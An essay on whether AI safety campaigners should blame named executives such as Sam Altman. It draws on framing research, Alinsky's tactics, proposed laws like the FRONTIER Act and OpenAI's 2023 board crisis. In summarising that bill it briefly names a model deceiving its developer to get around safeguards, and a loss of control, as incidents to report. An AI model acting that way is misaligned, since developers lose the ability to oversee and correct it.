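# Whether Blaming Individual Executives Helps or Hurts the Push for AI Safety Regulation

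## What personalized blame is and why AI campaigners disagree about it

Personalized blame means holding a named individual, not only a company or system, responsible for a harm in public campaigning. In the debate over artificial intelligence (AI) safety laws, these individuals are mainly Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of Claude; and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI. Campaigners who agree about the danger, and often about the law they want, still disagree about whether to direct public anger at these people. Some think anger at a person is what gets a law moving, while others think it drives away votes the law will need.

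The same complaint can have very different culprits. An invented message, in four versions that all make the same demand, shows the range:

- Sam Altman is putting the public at risk by building AI he cannot reliably control. Congress should require independent safety audits.
- OpenAI is putting the public at risk by building AI it cannot reliably control. Congress should require independent safety audits.
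- Tech billionaires are putting the public at risk by building AI they cannot reliably control. Congress should require independent safety audits.
- A race that no company can leave alone is putting the public at risk, because it pushes them all to build AI they cannot reliably control. Congress should require independent safety audits.

Whoever or whatever a campaign blames is its target. The targets in these messages are a person, a company, a group and a system.

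A person is the most concrete target. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that protesters outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 carried a sign demanding a pause from anyone who is not "consistently candid". OpenAI's board used that phrase in its statement when it briefly dismissed Altman in 2023, so readers who knew the reference could tell that the sign meant him, though it didn't name him. Since the April 2026 arson attack on Altman's home, covered in Axios' *AI backlash grows as industry splits on how to tell its story*, the argument has also been about the safety of the person named.

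A company outlasts its executives and can be taken to court. In November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI to stop them from developing systems that, in the plaintiffs' view, spread bioweapons and cyberattacks, according to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026). Suing five companies at once already comes close to blaming an industry.

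A group such as "tech billionaires" has no fixed membership, so listeners decide for themselves who belongs. Alex McCoy, who organizes left-wing support for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that the underlying problem is "an unaccountable set of billionaire investors and executives". Listeners may disagree about whether that set includes Amodei.

A system is the hardest target to picture. Felix de Simone, an organizer at the protest group PauseAI US, complained in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that some of his colleagues sort AI companies into good guys and bad guys, when they are all "participants in the same race to the bottom". He means that the companies' rivalry would endanger people whichever firm was ahead.

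Real messages mix the types. Even de Simone, who blames a race, adds that campaigners should not trust the industry.

### The rules that campaigners want

In this debate, AI safety regulation means legal duties on the companies that build "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The recurring demands are mandatory testing, reports to the government when something goes wrong, outside audits, and government authority to halt a dangerous model.

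The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, contains most of this. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes its rules for models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Large developers would have to publish a safety plan, undergo an independent audit every year and report critical incidents, such as the theft of a model, a loss of control over it, or a model deceiving its developer to get around safeguards. The largest developers, with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years, would also have to retain a government-licensed verifier with access to their unredacted records at any time. A verifier who judged that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend the model for up to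 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a final one, with renewal only on new evidence.

Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Its sponsors are a Democrat and a Republican (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Three states already have narrower laws. California and New York passed theirs in 2025, and in 2026 Illinois became the first to require outside safety auditors.

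The groups pushing for such rules are varied. Twenty organizations signed the letter that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) sent to Senate leaders in September 2026. They include groups formed around the risk of human extinction, such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, as well as Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies. They asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. They blamed "tech companies" and "AI companies" throughout and named no executive.

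Others apply pressure at elections. The group Guardrails Action threatened candidates who would not commit to safety rules with "active, mobilized opposition" (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). OpenAI has also asked Congress for mandatory rules, including tests that a model must pass before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Days later, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). A campaign can therefore target someone who supports the same bill.

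### How the culprit shapes the remedy

Sociologists describe what the four invented messages do as framing. A frame presents an issue in a way that identifies what is wrong, who caused it and what should be done. *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) divides framing into three tasks. Diagnostic framing identifies the problem and assigns blame. Prognostic framing proposes a solution, or at least a plan of attack. Motivational framing gives people a reason to join in.

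In each invented message, the first sentence is the diagnosis and the second is the prognosis. None includes the motivation, a reason for the listener to act. This omission matters because people can agree on a problem's causes and its solution without acting on either, as Snow and Benford observed in an earlier paper that Ciurel (2018) quotes.

People who agree about a problem can still disagree about who caused it. Benford found that members of the 1980s nuclear disarmament movement, who all feared the same weapons, quarrelled bitterly over whether to blame moral decline, runaway technology, the defense industry, capitalism, an outdated world order, the United States or the Soviet Union. AI campaigners are having the same kind of dispute, but over companies and their owners instead of superpowers.

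Movements fight over this because the diagnosis limits which remedies look sensible. Benford and Snow report that groups' solutions tend to match their account of the cause, though they rest this on a handful of case studies and treat it as an open empirical question. The AI case shows how the match could work for each target:

- If Altman is the problem, the natural remedies are to remove him or to make him personally liable. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement of Shared Principles on AI* includes a demand of this sort, criminal liability for executives responsible for certain egregious harms.
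- If OpenAI is the problem, audits, fines and lawsuits fit well, because they bear on an organization.
- If billionaires are the problem, the remedy has to reduce their power, and any rule they helped to write becomes suspect. In Fight for the Future's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), the digital rights group's director, Evan Greer, wants strict regulation but warns against rules that entrench the largest players.
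- If a race is the problem, a remedy has to bind all the racers at once. The lawmakers behind the three state laws proposed a jointly negotiated pact to pace development, with independent verification, according to the Office of Sen. Scott Wiener's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*. In their letter, which the New York State Assembly (2026) published, they call coordinated pacing "likely the only" kind of mechanism that can prevent a catastrophe.

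Whom a campaign blames is only loosely tied to the law it demands. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would bind firms according to their computing power, revenue and spending, so a campaign against Altman could consistently demand it. The choice of culprit has more effect on what counts as winning. A campaign against one man could lose its purpose if he resigned, even if no law had passed. A campaign that blames the AI race avoids that risk, but it would have trouble pointing to any victory short of a general agreement.

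Whether campaigners blame individuals or the AI race can also affect their motivation. Benford found that disarmament activists who stressed how severe and urgent the threat was weakened their own sense that they could do anything about it, and made up for this by appealing to duty. Blaming the AI race seems likely to have the same effect, since it describes a great danger that no single person can stop, whereas a named executive could decide differently tomorrow. This is an inference from one movement forty years ago, but the possibility of changing one person's decision is a large part of the appeal of naming people.

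People are not always angry at whatever they blame for a problem. Benford and Snow cite a survey of Dutch farmers who blamed the European Union for their troubles but were angry at the Dutch government. People may well accept that competition drives AI companies to take risks and still be furious with Sam Altman.

### Coalitions, laws and three outcomes

A coalition is the set of organizations, politicians and voters who back the same measure, whatever else they disagree about. Its breadth is how far it reaches across parties, classes and causes, as distinct from its size. Catherine Bracy leads a California coalition of more than forty labor, civil rights, consumer protection and privacy groups. They span many causes, but by Bracy's description in *The Critics are Right*, all of them lean left. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) covers a declaration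 of AI principles backed by the conservative figure Steve Bannon as well as progressives, unions and faith groups. That coalition is broader across parties, though its members may agree on much less.

A law is durable if it survives repeal, court challenge, weak enforcement and changes of government. Early AI rules have not been very durable. The Trump administration rescinded President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which included transparency requirements. The European Union moved to weaken and delay its AI Act after passing it, as Transformer describes. State laws can also be preempted, meaning that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The FRONTIER Act has a preemption clause directed at the state safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. The signatories of the ARI letter asked Congress to leave states free to go further than the federal rules, so people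 who want AI safety regulation can disagree about a safety bill for reasons unrelated to blame.

Arguments about blame often conflate dislike of an executive, support for a rule, and passage of a law. Dislike and support are attitudes, one toward a person and the other toward a policy. Passage is an act of a legislature, and it depends partly on committee chairs, lobbyists and the legislative calendar.

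Dislike of AI executives can turn into support for regulation, as it does for Greer, who says Congress should regulate the billionaires because the public cannot trust anything they say. It can also reduce that support. The forum post *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are the public faces of AI safety* argues that ordinary people "smell a rat" when the two men bring up the dangers of AI, and so turn against AI safety itself. Both are opinions about how people react, and neither is backed by measurements.

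Nor is support certain to lead to passage. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that by mid-September 2026, eleven AI bills had made it through committee and none had reached a vote of the full House. That same week, OpenAI endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act, including its audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A campaign could make Altman unpopular, or even win him over, without getting a law passed.

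### The three positions

Some campaigners want to name executives because they think a few identifiable people make the dangerous decisions, and that the public will turn against a person sooner than an institution. Others want to blame no one because they think the danger comes from competition between firms. They argue that a lasting law needs support from both parties and some cooperation from the industry, and that personal attacks put both at risk. A third group wants to blame companies and owners collectively because it thinks power lies with the firms and the people who profit from them, so replacing one chief executive would change little.

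Few people hold any of these positions in pure form. A commenter on the forum post *A Tale of Two Sams* suggests treating Altman more or less the way most AI safety advocates treat Musk, which means keeping a distance and describing his good and bad qualities honestly, without becoming a movement against him.

In AI, unlike in most industries that campaigners target, several of the people who might be blamed were among the first to warn of the danger. In a survey quoted by Transformer, Daniel Filan, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, compared this to discovering that the three biggest oil companies had all been founded by people deeply worried about climate change. Anyone who blames Altman or Amodei has to decide whether his warnings count for or against him.

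## The case for naming executives

People who want to name executives make a moral argument that the executives' own warnings about AI make their conduct worse. To use Filan's comparison, an oil founder who feared climate change and drilled anyway looks worse than one who never thought about it. They also make a tactical argument, which predates AI and would apply to any industry, that a movement makes no progress until it has someone to be angry with. The organizer Saul Alinsky is the best-known advocate of this view, and the sociologist William Gamson offered a theory of why it might be true.

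### Alinsky's rule

Alinsky organized poor neighborhoods, first in Chicago, to win concessions from landlords, employers and city officials. The last of the thirteen rules of tactics in his *Rules for Radicals* (1971) is "Pick the target, freeze it, personalize it, and polarize it," and he gives a reason for each step.

A campaign has to pick one target because many people share responsibility for almost every wrong in a modern city. Alinsky advises choosing a target by vulnerability and asking where the organization has the power to start. When the Woodlawn Organization, a black neighborhood group in Chicago, fought school segregation, it went after the school superintendent, Benjamin Willis. Alinsky admits that Willis could have made a good reply, that the schools were segregated because the neighborhoods were, and that the campaigners should change those. Alinsky still shivered at the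 thought, because breaking up segregated housing would have taken fifteen years and more power than the group had.

When Alinsky says to freeze the target, he means refusing to let the target pass the blame to others. A company president points to the board, and the board points to the shareholders. Chicago's mayor could blame a nominating committee for an all-white list of school board candidates, while the committee could answer that the mayor made the appointments. Alinsky concedes that this buck-passing is "somewhat legitimate", but he ignores it and expects the other culprits to reveal themselves by defending the target.

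Alinsky argued that the target must be a person because nobody can work up enough hostility against a building or a corporation. His model was John L. Lewis, who led the radical wing of American labor in the 1930s and attacked General Motors by attacking its president, Alfred Sloan.

Polarizing a conflict forces everyone else to choose a side. Alinsky writes that a leader may privately think his cause 52 percent right, but once he has decided, he must treat it as 100 percent right and the opposition as 100 percent wrong. Some liberals objected that Willis went to church, gave to charity and was a good family man. Alinsky thought it "political idiocy" to mention such things in the middle of a fight.

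The method involves deliberate exaggeration, and Alinsky was open about it. In an earlier book, quoted by infed, he wrote that the radical hates his opponents "not as persons but as symbols". A former organizer, writing in The American Interest in 2016, admired Alinsky's faith in democracy but objected most to his readiness to demonize people. An organizer may be able to keep the person and the symbol apart, but some of his listeners won't, and AI campaigners have had to take that risk seriously since the arson attack on Sam Altman's home.

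Alinsky's twelfth rule, "The price of a successful attack is a constructive alternative", also applies to AI. He warns that the enemy may suddenly agree and ask what to do. A campaign against Altman would face this problem immediately, since OpenAI already asks Congress for mandatory safety rules. The campaign would need to know exactly how its own bill was better than the rules OpenAI supports.

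### Why anger needs someone to blame

Alinsky asserted that people cannot hate an abstraction, and Gamson tried to explain why. For *Talking Politics* (1992), he studied conversations among about forty groups of working people in the Boston area about affirmative action, nuclear power, troubled industries and the Arab–Israeli conflict. He looked for injustice, agency and identity, the three components of a frame that can move people to act together. Agency is the belief that "we" can change something, and identity is the sense of who "we" are, usually against some "they". Injustice is moral indignation at identifiable human actors who carry some responsibility for the harm. Gamson calls this "hot cognition", a term he borrows from psychologists for a judgment with emotion in it.

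Gamson's later chapter *Constructing Social Protest* (1995) explains what goes wrong when people have no one to blame. They may think it unfair when rain spoils their parade, but they can hardly be indignant with the weather. If they blame their troubles on "the system" or "human nature", they learn to accept what they cannot change. Gamson adds that anyone who wants to prevent protest should therefore describe the causes of harm as abstractly as possible. On that reasoning, campaigners who blame an AI race and nobody in it are helping the companies avoid protest. Polletta and Chen (2011), in a review of framing research, also say that a successful frame needs a clear "we" and an obvious "they".

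But Gamson's argument doesn't single out executives. He says the actors may be corporations, government agencies or groups, so "OpenAI" or "tech billionaires" could work as well as "Sam Altman". A frame can also present them as constrained by larger forces, provided they have some part in causing or continuing the harm. A campaigner could therefore blame both Altman and the AI race in the same speech without contradiction.

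Gamson also worries about anger at the wrong people. When the American steel industry was failing in the 1970s, news coverage gave the public Japanese competitors and costly safety regulations to blame, but left out the steel companies' decisions to stop investing. He also notes that when indignation depends on exposing bad guys, removing them soothes it. He advises finding concrete targets who are connected to the broader forces and can affect them. This test is harder to meet than Alinsky's, because a person can be vulnerable without being able to change much.

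The evidence that a culprit is necessary is mixed. *Emotion and Blame in Collective Action* compares the Russian minorities of Kyrgyzstan and Latvia after the Soviet Union broke up, and attributes the amicable tone of Russian politics in Kyrgyzstan to the lack of a concrete source of blame. So the Russians there did mobilize, but less angrily. Nuclear power also fits Gamson's argument poorly. He found very few injustice frames in media coverage of it, yet citizen action against it became and remained visible. Activists may have supplied the indignation themselves, but a movement against a dangerous technology evidently didn't need the news to give it someone to blame.

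Gamson also describes experiments in which the political scientist Shanto Iyengar altered television reports so that some presented an issue through a particular case or event, while others presented general conditions and statistics. Viewers of the particular cases were less likely to hold public officials responsible for the problem or for fixing it. A news story about Altman's character might likewise leave people disgusted with Altman but no keener on regulation. This is only a possibility, because Iyengar tested news formats and not the naming of villains.

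### The AI version

Campaigners also argue that the few chief executives who direct the companies building the most powerful AI systems have said publicly that the technology could kill everyone. The campaigners blame these executives, rather than the race between companies, because the executives know the danger and decide every year to continue.

In May 2023, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Elon Musk had signed a letter that March asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and started xAI the same year. Tobacco executives told Congress in 1994 that they did not believe nicotine was addictive, and campaigners had to prove that they knew better. Campaigners for AI regulation can show that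 executives knew of the risks by quoting their public warnings.

Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, made a moral case for naming executives in *A Tale of Two Sams*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 22 May 2024. Miller thought the evidence against Sam Altman of OpenAI was at least as compelling as the evidence against Sam Bankman-Fried had been before his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022. Bankman-Fried, whom a jury later convicted of fraud, had been one of the biggest donors to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Miller cited Altman's fight with OpenAI's board, the company's use of copyrighted work to train its models, the agreements that stopped former staff from criticizing it, a voice that sounded like the actress Scarlett Johansson, and the breakup of the Superalignment team,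 which was supposed to work out how to control very advanced AI.

The comparison with Bankman-Fried is weaker than it sounds. Outsiders had little evidence against him before November 2022, so having as much evidence against Altman shows little. Bankman-Fried also hid what he was doing with his customers' money, while Altman builds AI in full view of investors and governments. Miller's list is a reason not to trust Altman with a dangerous technology, but it doesn't show that he is the source of the danger, because an honest chief executive in the same race might build the same systems. Another forum post, *The deepest atheist*, predicted that Altman would fall as Bankman-Fried did, which has not happened.

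Miller's broader argument came in 2025. Nate Soares, a prominent advocate of halting advanced AI, had urged people to state their fears plainly in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. Miller replied, in *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working...*, that warning about abstract risks was not enough. He made three main points:

- People judge people. Moral judgments attach to agents more readily than to a runaway competition or a bad outcome in game theory.
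- Politeness undermines the warning. A parent who says that someone is threatening the children, and then declines to denounce him, does not sound frightened.
- Persuasion has had its chance. Safety researchers have talked to AI developers for a decade and gone to work inside the companies, and the technology has still run ahead of the safety research.

Another commenter answered that campaigners should call the work and the company's goal evil, but be slow to call a person evil. Miller replied that Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Alexandr Wang, whom Meta had hired to lead its AI work, were paying people hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars a year to ignore their qualms, although most of those people knew that they were probably raising the risk of extinction. In his view, this makes the evil "very individual, and very specific".

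That is a fair point about responsibility, since someone who takes a fortune to do what he believes is dangerous can't plead ignorance or necessity. It is much less convincing as a reason to single out four men. By Miller's own account, the guilt extends to thousands of well-paid employees, and competition between the companies pushes salaries up. Miller accepts that the guilt extends that far. In a comment on the forum, he says he is willing to stigmatize the whole industry, describes stigma as "a powerful but blunt instrument", and proposes taking advantage of how easy Altman has made himself to stigmatize. So Miller, like Alinsky, would choose whom to name partly for convenience, and that person may not be the most reckless executive.

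Miller hopes that shame will drive employees to quit and blow the whistle. One of the people he had in mind, who works on alignment at OpenAI, replied in the same thread that the shaming only made him less willing to talk to such critics, though he objected mainly to a comparison with the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann that others had introduced. One reply is weak evidence, but it is the opposite of the reaction Miller's plan requires.

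### How much the executives control

The claim about control is truer of some companies than others. OpenAI's board was able to remove Altman in November 2023, though he returned within days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave and Microsoft offered them jobs. His power came from employees and investors who wanted the work to continue, and they would probably want it to continue under a successor. Anthropic announced in 2023 that a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company would eventually choose most of its board. The claim fits Musk best, because he founded xAI and controls it as an owner.

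The case for naming executives requires only that they can concede something worth having. A chief executive can delay a model, publish test results, report accidents, or call off lobbyists who are working against a bill. Saul Alinsky targeted Benjamin Willis, Chicago's school superintendent, even though Willis had not segregated the city. Campaigners do exaggerate when they say that a few men decide whether AI will be safe, because no executive, not even Musk, can stop rival firms from carrying on without him.

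The claim that executives carry on regardless also needs updating, because the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development in 2026. Campaigners can fairly say that the companies may not actually slow down, but they now have to show that the executives are failing to do what they promised. This fits Alinsky's fourth rule, which is to make the enemy live up to its own book of rules.

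### From a landlord to Congress

Alinsky mostly fought people who could grant his demands themselves. To beat a slum landlord, the Woodlawn group bused black pickets to the white suburb where he lived. His neighbors phoned and told him to get rid of the pickets or move out, and he signed an agreement. Alinsky admits he was exploiting the neighbors' racism. In another case, a department store opened 186 new jobs after his organizers leaked a plan to fill it with 3,000 black shoppers, who would order goods for delivery and then refuse them. Alinsky names no villain in that story, and the threat was to the store's sales. Waging Nonviolence calls his stories "usually exaggerated".

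Company executives can't enact laws, so Altman could give in completely and Congress might still do nothing, as it did with the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee by September 2026. According to The American Interest, Hillary Rodham, later Hillary Clinton, made a similar objection to Alinsky's approach in her 1969 college thesis. She argued that many problems of the poor didn't start in their neighborhoods and couldn't be solved there, and she was disappointed that Alinsky seemed unable to develop a national program. The organizers who followed him preferred narrow local demands, such as a stop sign at a dangerous corner, to divisive national issues. According to Waging Nonviolence, only a handful of the organizations Alinsky himself started lasted more than three years, a discouraging record for a movement that needs a law enforced for decades.

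Alinsky adapted the method once, against the camera company Eastman Kodak in the 1960s. FIGHT, a black organization in Rochester, New York, wanted Kodak to recognize it as the bargaining agent for the city's black ghetto. Demonstrations in Rochester would only have embarrassed a company with customers all over the world, and a boycott would have meant asking Americans to stop taking pictures. So Alinsky asked churches that held Kodak stock to assign their shareholder votes to FIGHT, though he had no hope of outvoting management. He wanted senators and congressmen to see that these churches' members might vote the same way in elections, and he was preparing the ground for a Senate hearing. Kodak recognized FIGHT, and Xerox then did the same. Alinsky had mocked a Kodak director by name when he arrived in town, but his leverage ultimately came from politicians' fear of losing votes.

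The closest example of Alinsky's method in a national legislative fight came from conservatives. MPR News' *Alinsky rules, and not just among radicals* (2009) describes Tea Party activists using similar tactics at town hall meetings that summer to oppose President Obama's health care plan. They confronted members of Congress, who had votes on the bill, though it passed the next year anyway. The groups that now threaten candidates who refuse to commit to AI safety rules are following Alinsky more closely than protesters who carry placards about Altman. Naming Altman could still help these groups if it made lawmakers afraid to be seen siding with him. People tend to punish a specific culprit more harshly than an unspecified one, which psychologists call the identifiable wrongdoer effect. But people who want to punish Altman would also have to want audits, and their demand would have to give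 senators a reason to vote for them.

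## The case against naming a villain

A campaign could turn anger at Sam Altman into votes for mandatory audits and still be a mistake. Altman might make little difference to how OpenAI behaves, or the anger might drive away allies and bargaining partners the campaign needs later. People who prefer not to name a villain have made similar arguments about competition between firms, the causes of the danger, the standing of AI safety experts, and how enemies misjudge each other.

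### Would a successor do the same?

A chief executive who delayed a model for more testing would give his rivals time to overtake him. He would lose customers and investors, and researchers who want to work on the best systems would leave. Either his board would replace him or his company would stop mattering, so the chief executives who last are the ones willing to keep up. If that is right, and a campaign drove Altman out, his successor would do the same things.

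OpenAI's directors came close to testing this in November 2023. They fired Altman on Friday the 17th, and by Sunday they had chosen Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, to run the company. Shear was its third leader in three days and had publicly supported a slowdown, according to Axios' *Who is Emmett Shear, OpenAI's new interim CEO after Altman's ouster* (2023). In remarks quoted by Vice, he said that if AI was then moving at a speed of 10 and a pause meant 0, the aim should be 1 or 2.

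By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed the letter threatening to leave for Microsoft (*OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, The Irish Times, 2023). Emmett Shear, Sam Altman's replacement, lasted about 72 hours and said he was "deeply pleased" with Altman's return (Taylor, *Emmett Shear lasted just 72 hours as Sam Altman's replacement*, 2023).

Shear's brief time leading OpenAI is weaker evidence for replaceability than it seems. He wanted to go much slower, and the company's employees and investors rejected him, but he never got as far as slowing anything down, and there is no sign that the staff were resisting a slowdown. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the affair for OpenAI. According to the summary OpenAI published, it concluded that the directors had acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not out of concern about safety or the pace of development.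 That conclusion calls for some caution, because WilmerHale's client was the board that had taken Altman back.

The people who fired Sam Altman have given much the same account under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Helen Toner, one of the directors, described a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, spent a year gathering evidence of Altman's dishonesty and testified that his conduct did not serve any grand goal, including the creation of safe AI, as The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported. Safety was therefore part of Sutskever's concern, but the directors weren't trying to slow OpenAI down.

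The affair also contains evidence that executives can be hard to replace. Noam Brown, a researcher who signed the letter, said that without Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, "there will be no OpenAI left to govern" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). Sutskever says he changed sides to save the company from destruction. Altman was evidently very hard to replace at OpenAI, but the same researchers could have continued their work at Microsoft. Removing him might therefore have wrecked one company without slowing AI much.

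OpenAI hasn't had a successor to Altman who stayed for a year or two, so there has been no proper test of whether replacing him would change the company. The companies founded by people who left OpenAI are probably better evidence. Seven of its former leaders started Anthropic, and Musk, who helped found OpenAI, later started xAI. People who disagreed with Altman, or disliked him, ended up competing with him to build the same technology. CBS News reported that by May 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all moving toward selling shares to the public.

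Those who favor naming executives can also cite this history. Musk chose to start xAI. Altman testified that he and his co-founders created OpenAI partly because they thought no one person should control human-level AI, and OpenAI became one more competitor. On this view, a race between companies is partly the result of decisions by a few founders, each of whom had a reason to think his own entry would help.

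A second reply is that campaigners can ask executives for something that competition does not prevent. Transformer reported that the protesters outside Anthropic in March 2026 wanted chief executives to commit to a pause if everyone else paused too. An executive who makes that promise gives up nothing to his rivals, so he can't cite competition as his reason for refusing. This demand is compatible with most of the replaceability argument. But the promise has no effect until all the companies make it, and then someone has to check that they keep it, which brings campaigners back to needing a law.

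### What causes the problem

Someone who accepts that executives make real choices may still think that blaming them gets the problem wrong. The fullest version of this argument comes from climate politics. The Breakthrough Institute's *There Are No Villains in Climate Change* (2023) is an attack on "Exxon Knew", a campaign by environmental groups that accuses the oil company of hiding what it knew about global warming. The institute, a think tank that favors technological solutions to environmental problems, gives three reasons why oil companies can't be the main cause:

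- Governments own most of the fuel. They hold roughly 80 percent of the world's oil reserves and 60 percent of its gas, and national oil companies pump more than half of the oil.
- Poorer countries burn most of it. In 2019 the members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, used 187 exajoules of fossil energy, against 302 exajoules everywhere else.
- Until recently the alternatives cost far too much. Wind power cost about $200 per megawatt-hour in 1990 and solar power about $400 as late as 2010, against roughly $50 and $70 when the essay appeared.

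The institute argues that if campaigners sued Exxon out of existence, most emissions would continue and nobody would have invented a cleaner way to make cement. It thinks the search for a corporate villain has led the climate movement to fight individual pipelines and nuclear power, which emits almost no carbon.

The institute concedes that Exxon funded groups that denied climate science, and it wants obstruction by oil companies exposed and punished. It cites research by the political scientists Dominik Stecula and Erik Merkley, who found little evidence that the denial campaign reached the public but thought it might have influenced Republican officeholders.

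With that last point, the institute concedes more than it acknowledges. Its three facts explain why people burn fossil fuels. Campaigners against Exxon mostly want to explain why governments did so little about it, and a company that influenced one party's legislators matters to that explanation even if it never changed a voter's mind. *Steering the Climate Discourse*, a 2025 chapter, makes this reply directly, saying that oil and gas producers "actively work" with news outlets, social media platforms and public relations firms to spread disinformation that delays climate policy. Stecula himself is the lead author of another chapter, *Understanding the Political and Psychological Roots of Climate Misinformation* (2025), on why such obstruction can succeed. It describes a shift from denying the science to attacking the remedies.

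The same reply applies to AI. The race between companies continues partly because governments have not stopped it, and some people pay to keep things that way. Transformer reported in April 2026 that Leading the Future, a network of pro-AI political committees backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, had raised more than $75 million and claimed to have raised $140 million. Campaigners can't sensibly treat competition as inevitable when its beneficiaries are spending that much on elections. But this is a reason to name the donors, who may not be the famous chief executives.

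The institute's facts about oil also apply poorly to AI. A handful of private companies build the most capable systems, so rules for a few firms would cover most of the activity campaigners worry about, at least until foreign competitors catch up. Audits and incident reports also don't depend on an invention like cheap solar power. The comparison does hold for controlling AI systems much more capable than people, because nobody yet knows how to do that and anger at Altman won't produce a method.

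A commenter on an AI safety forum made a similar complaint about how users discussed Altman. The commenter wrote that treating him as uniquely machiavellian was naive and misleading, and that users' interest in individuals came more from tribal instinct than from analysis. Another user asked whether their account of Altman was false or only incomplete, but the commenter had no time to explain.

Others in the thread gave reasons for paying attention to particular people and firms. Governments may regulate a company more gently if it seems responsible, so evidence that it is not really trying is useful. Researchers who care about safety have tended to join whichever company has the best reputation for it, and they need to know if that reputation is undeserved. Finally, safety methods might exist but have drawbacks, in which case the outcome would depend on who was willing to use them anyway.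 These are good reasons to investigate executives but weaker reasons to build a public campaign around one, because regulators and job applicants can use the information without a campaign.

### Spending the experts' credibility

In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the think tank Carnegie, argued that a popular movement could ruin AI safety's two political assets: its experts' credibility and a real but vague public preference for regulation. He does not discuss naming executives, but most campaigns that name them are trying to build the kind of movement he opposes.

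Leicht argues that public goodwill is useful because politicians believe it is genuine. When Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, 99 senators voted to strike it, and Leicht thinks they did so because the opposition looked like a grassroots revolt. If AI safety donors had been organizing it, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed the phone calls as paid for. Administration officials were already watching where AI safety money went. Politicians care about 5,000 activists because they indicate what millions of people think, and activists recruited by a funder are poor evidence of that.

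Leicht also expects a movement to drift from its original aims. Useful safety policy changes as the technology does. For example, he considers rules triggered at 10²⁵ computing operations already unworkable. Experts can drop such a demand in a week, but people who have marched for it will see the change as betrayal. A road safety campaign can count deaths and adjust its demands, but no one can observe whether the risk of extinction is falling. People who joined because they dislike technology companies or fear for their jobs would gradually take the movement over.

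Finally, the experts would share the blame for the activists' excesses. Leicht accepts that moderates can benefit from a radical wing, but only if outsiders can tell the two apart, and in AI safety they often have the same funders. The Center for AI Safety, for example, hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to lead its public engagement, and parted with him a little over two weeks later, when clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the labs down. Sherman told Transformer that he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want the work shut down.

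Naming a villain would make some of this worse and some of it better. Anger at Altman would attract the people Leicht expects to take over, who would have no particular interest in computing thresholds. But a campaign against a person has the visible results that Leicht says AI safety lacks, though Altman might back down on something minor.

The usual reply is that unused goodwill is worth little. According to *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), the public wants AI regulated but gives the issue low priority, and elites and institutions decide low-priority issues. Because the technology lobby is strong and the administration is sympathetic, the paper predicts that the industry will win by default. Alex McCoy of Humans First, who sees Leicht's view as typical of an "anti-politics" in AI safety, says that Congress will legislate one way or another and that organized constituencies will shape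 the result.

Leicht's own example partly supports them, since Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, who led the revolt against the moratorium, are populists. He probably also overestimates the experts' standing. Many AI safety researchers have ties to effective altruism, and Transformer quotes a former Biden official who told Politico that people on the left in Washington "think EAs are the devil".

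The public mood has also changed since Leicht wrote. When ChinaTalk interviewed him in 2026, its host described data center protests across the country and a level of public attention that felt very different from six months before. The charge that the anger is manufactured is less convincing when so much of it is visibly spontaneous. Guilt by association is now the bigger danger, particularly since the arson attack on Altman's home. Leicht prefers narrow groups with a cause of their own, which might avoid that danger. He cites Encode, a youth organization that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material.

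### Misjudging the enemy

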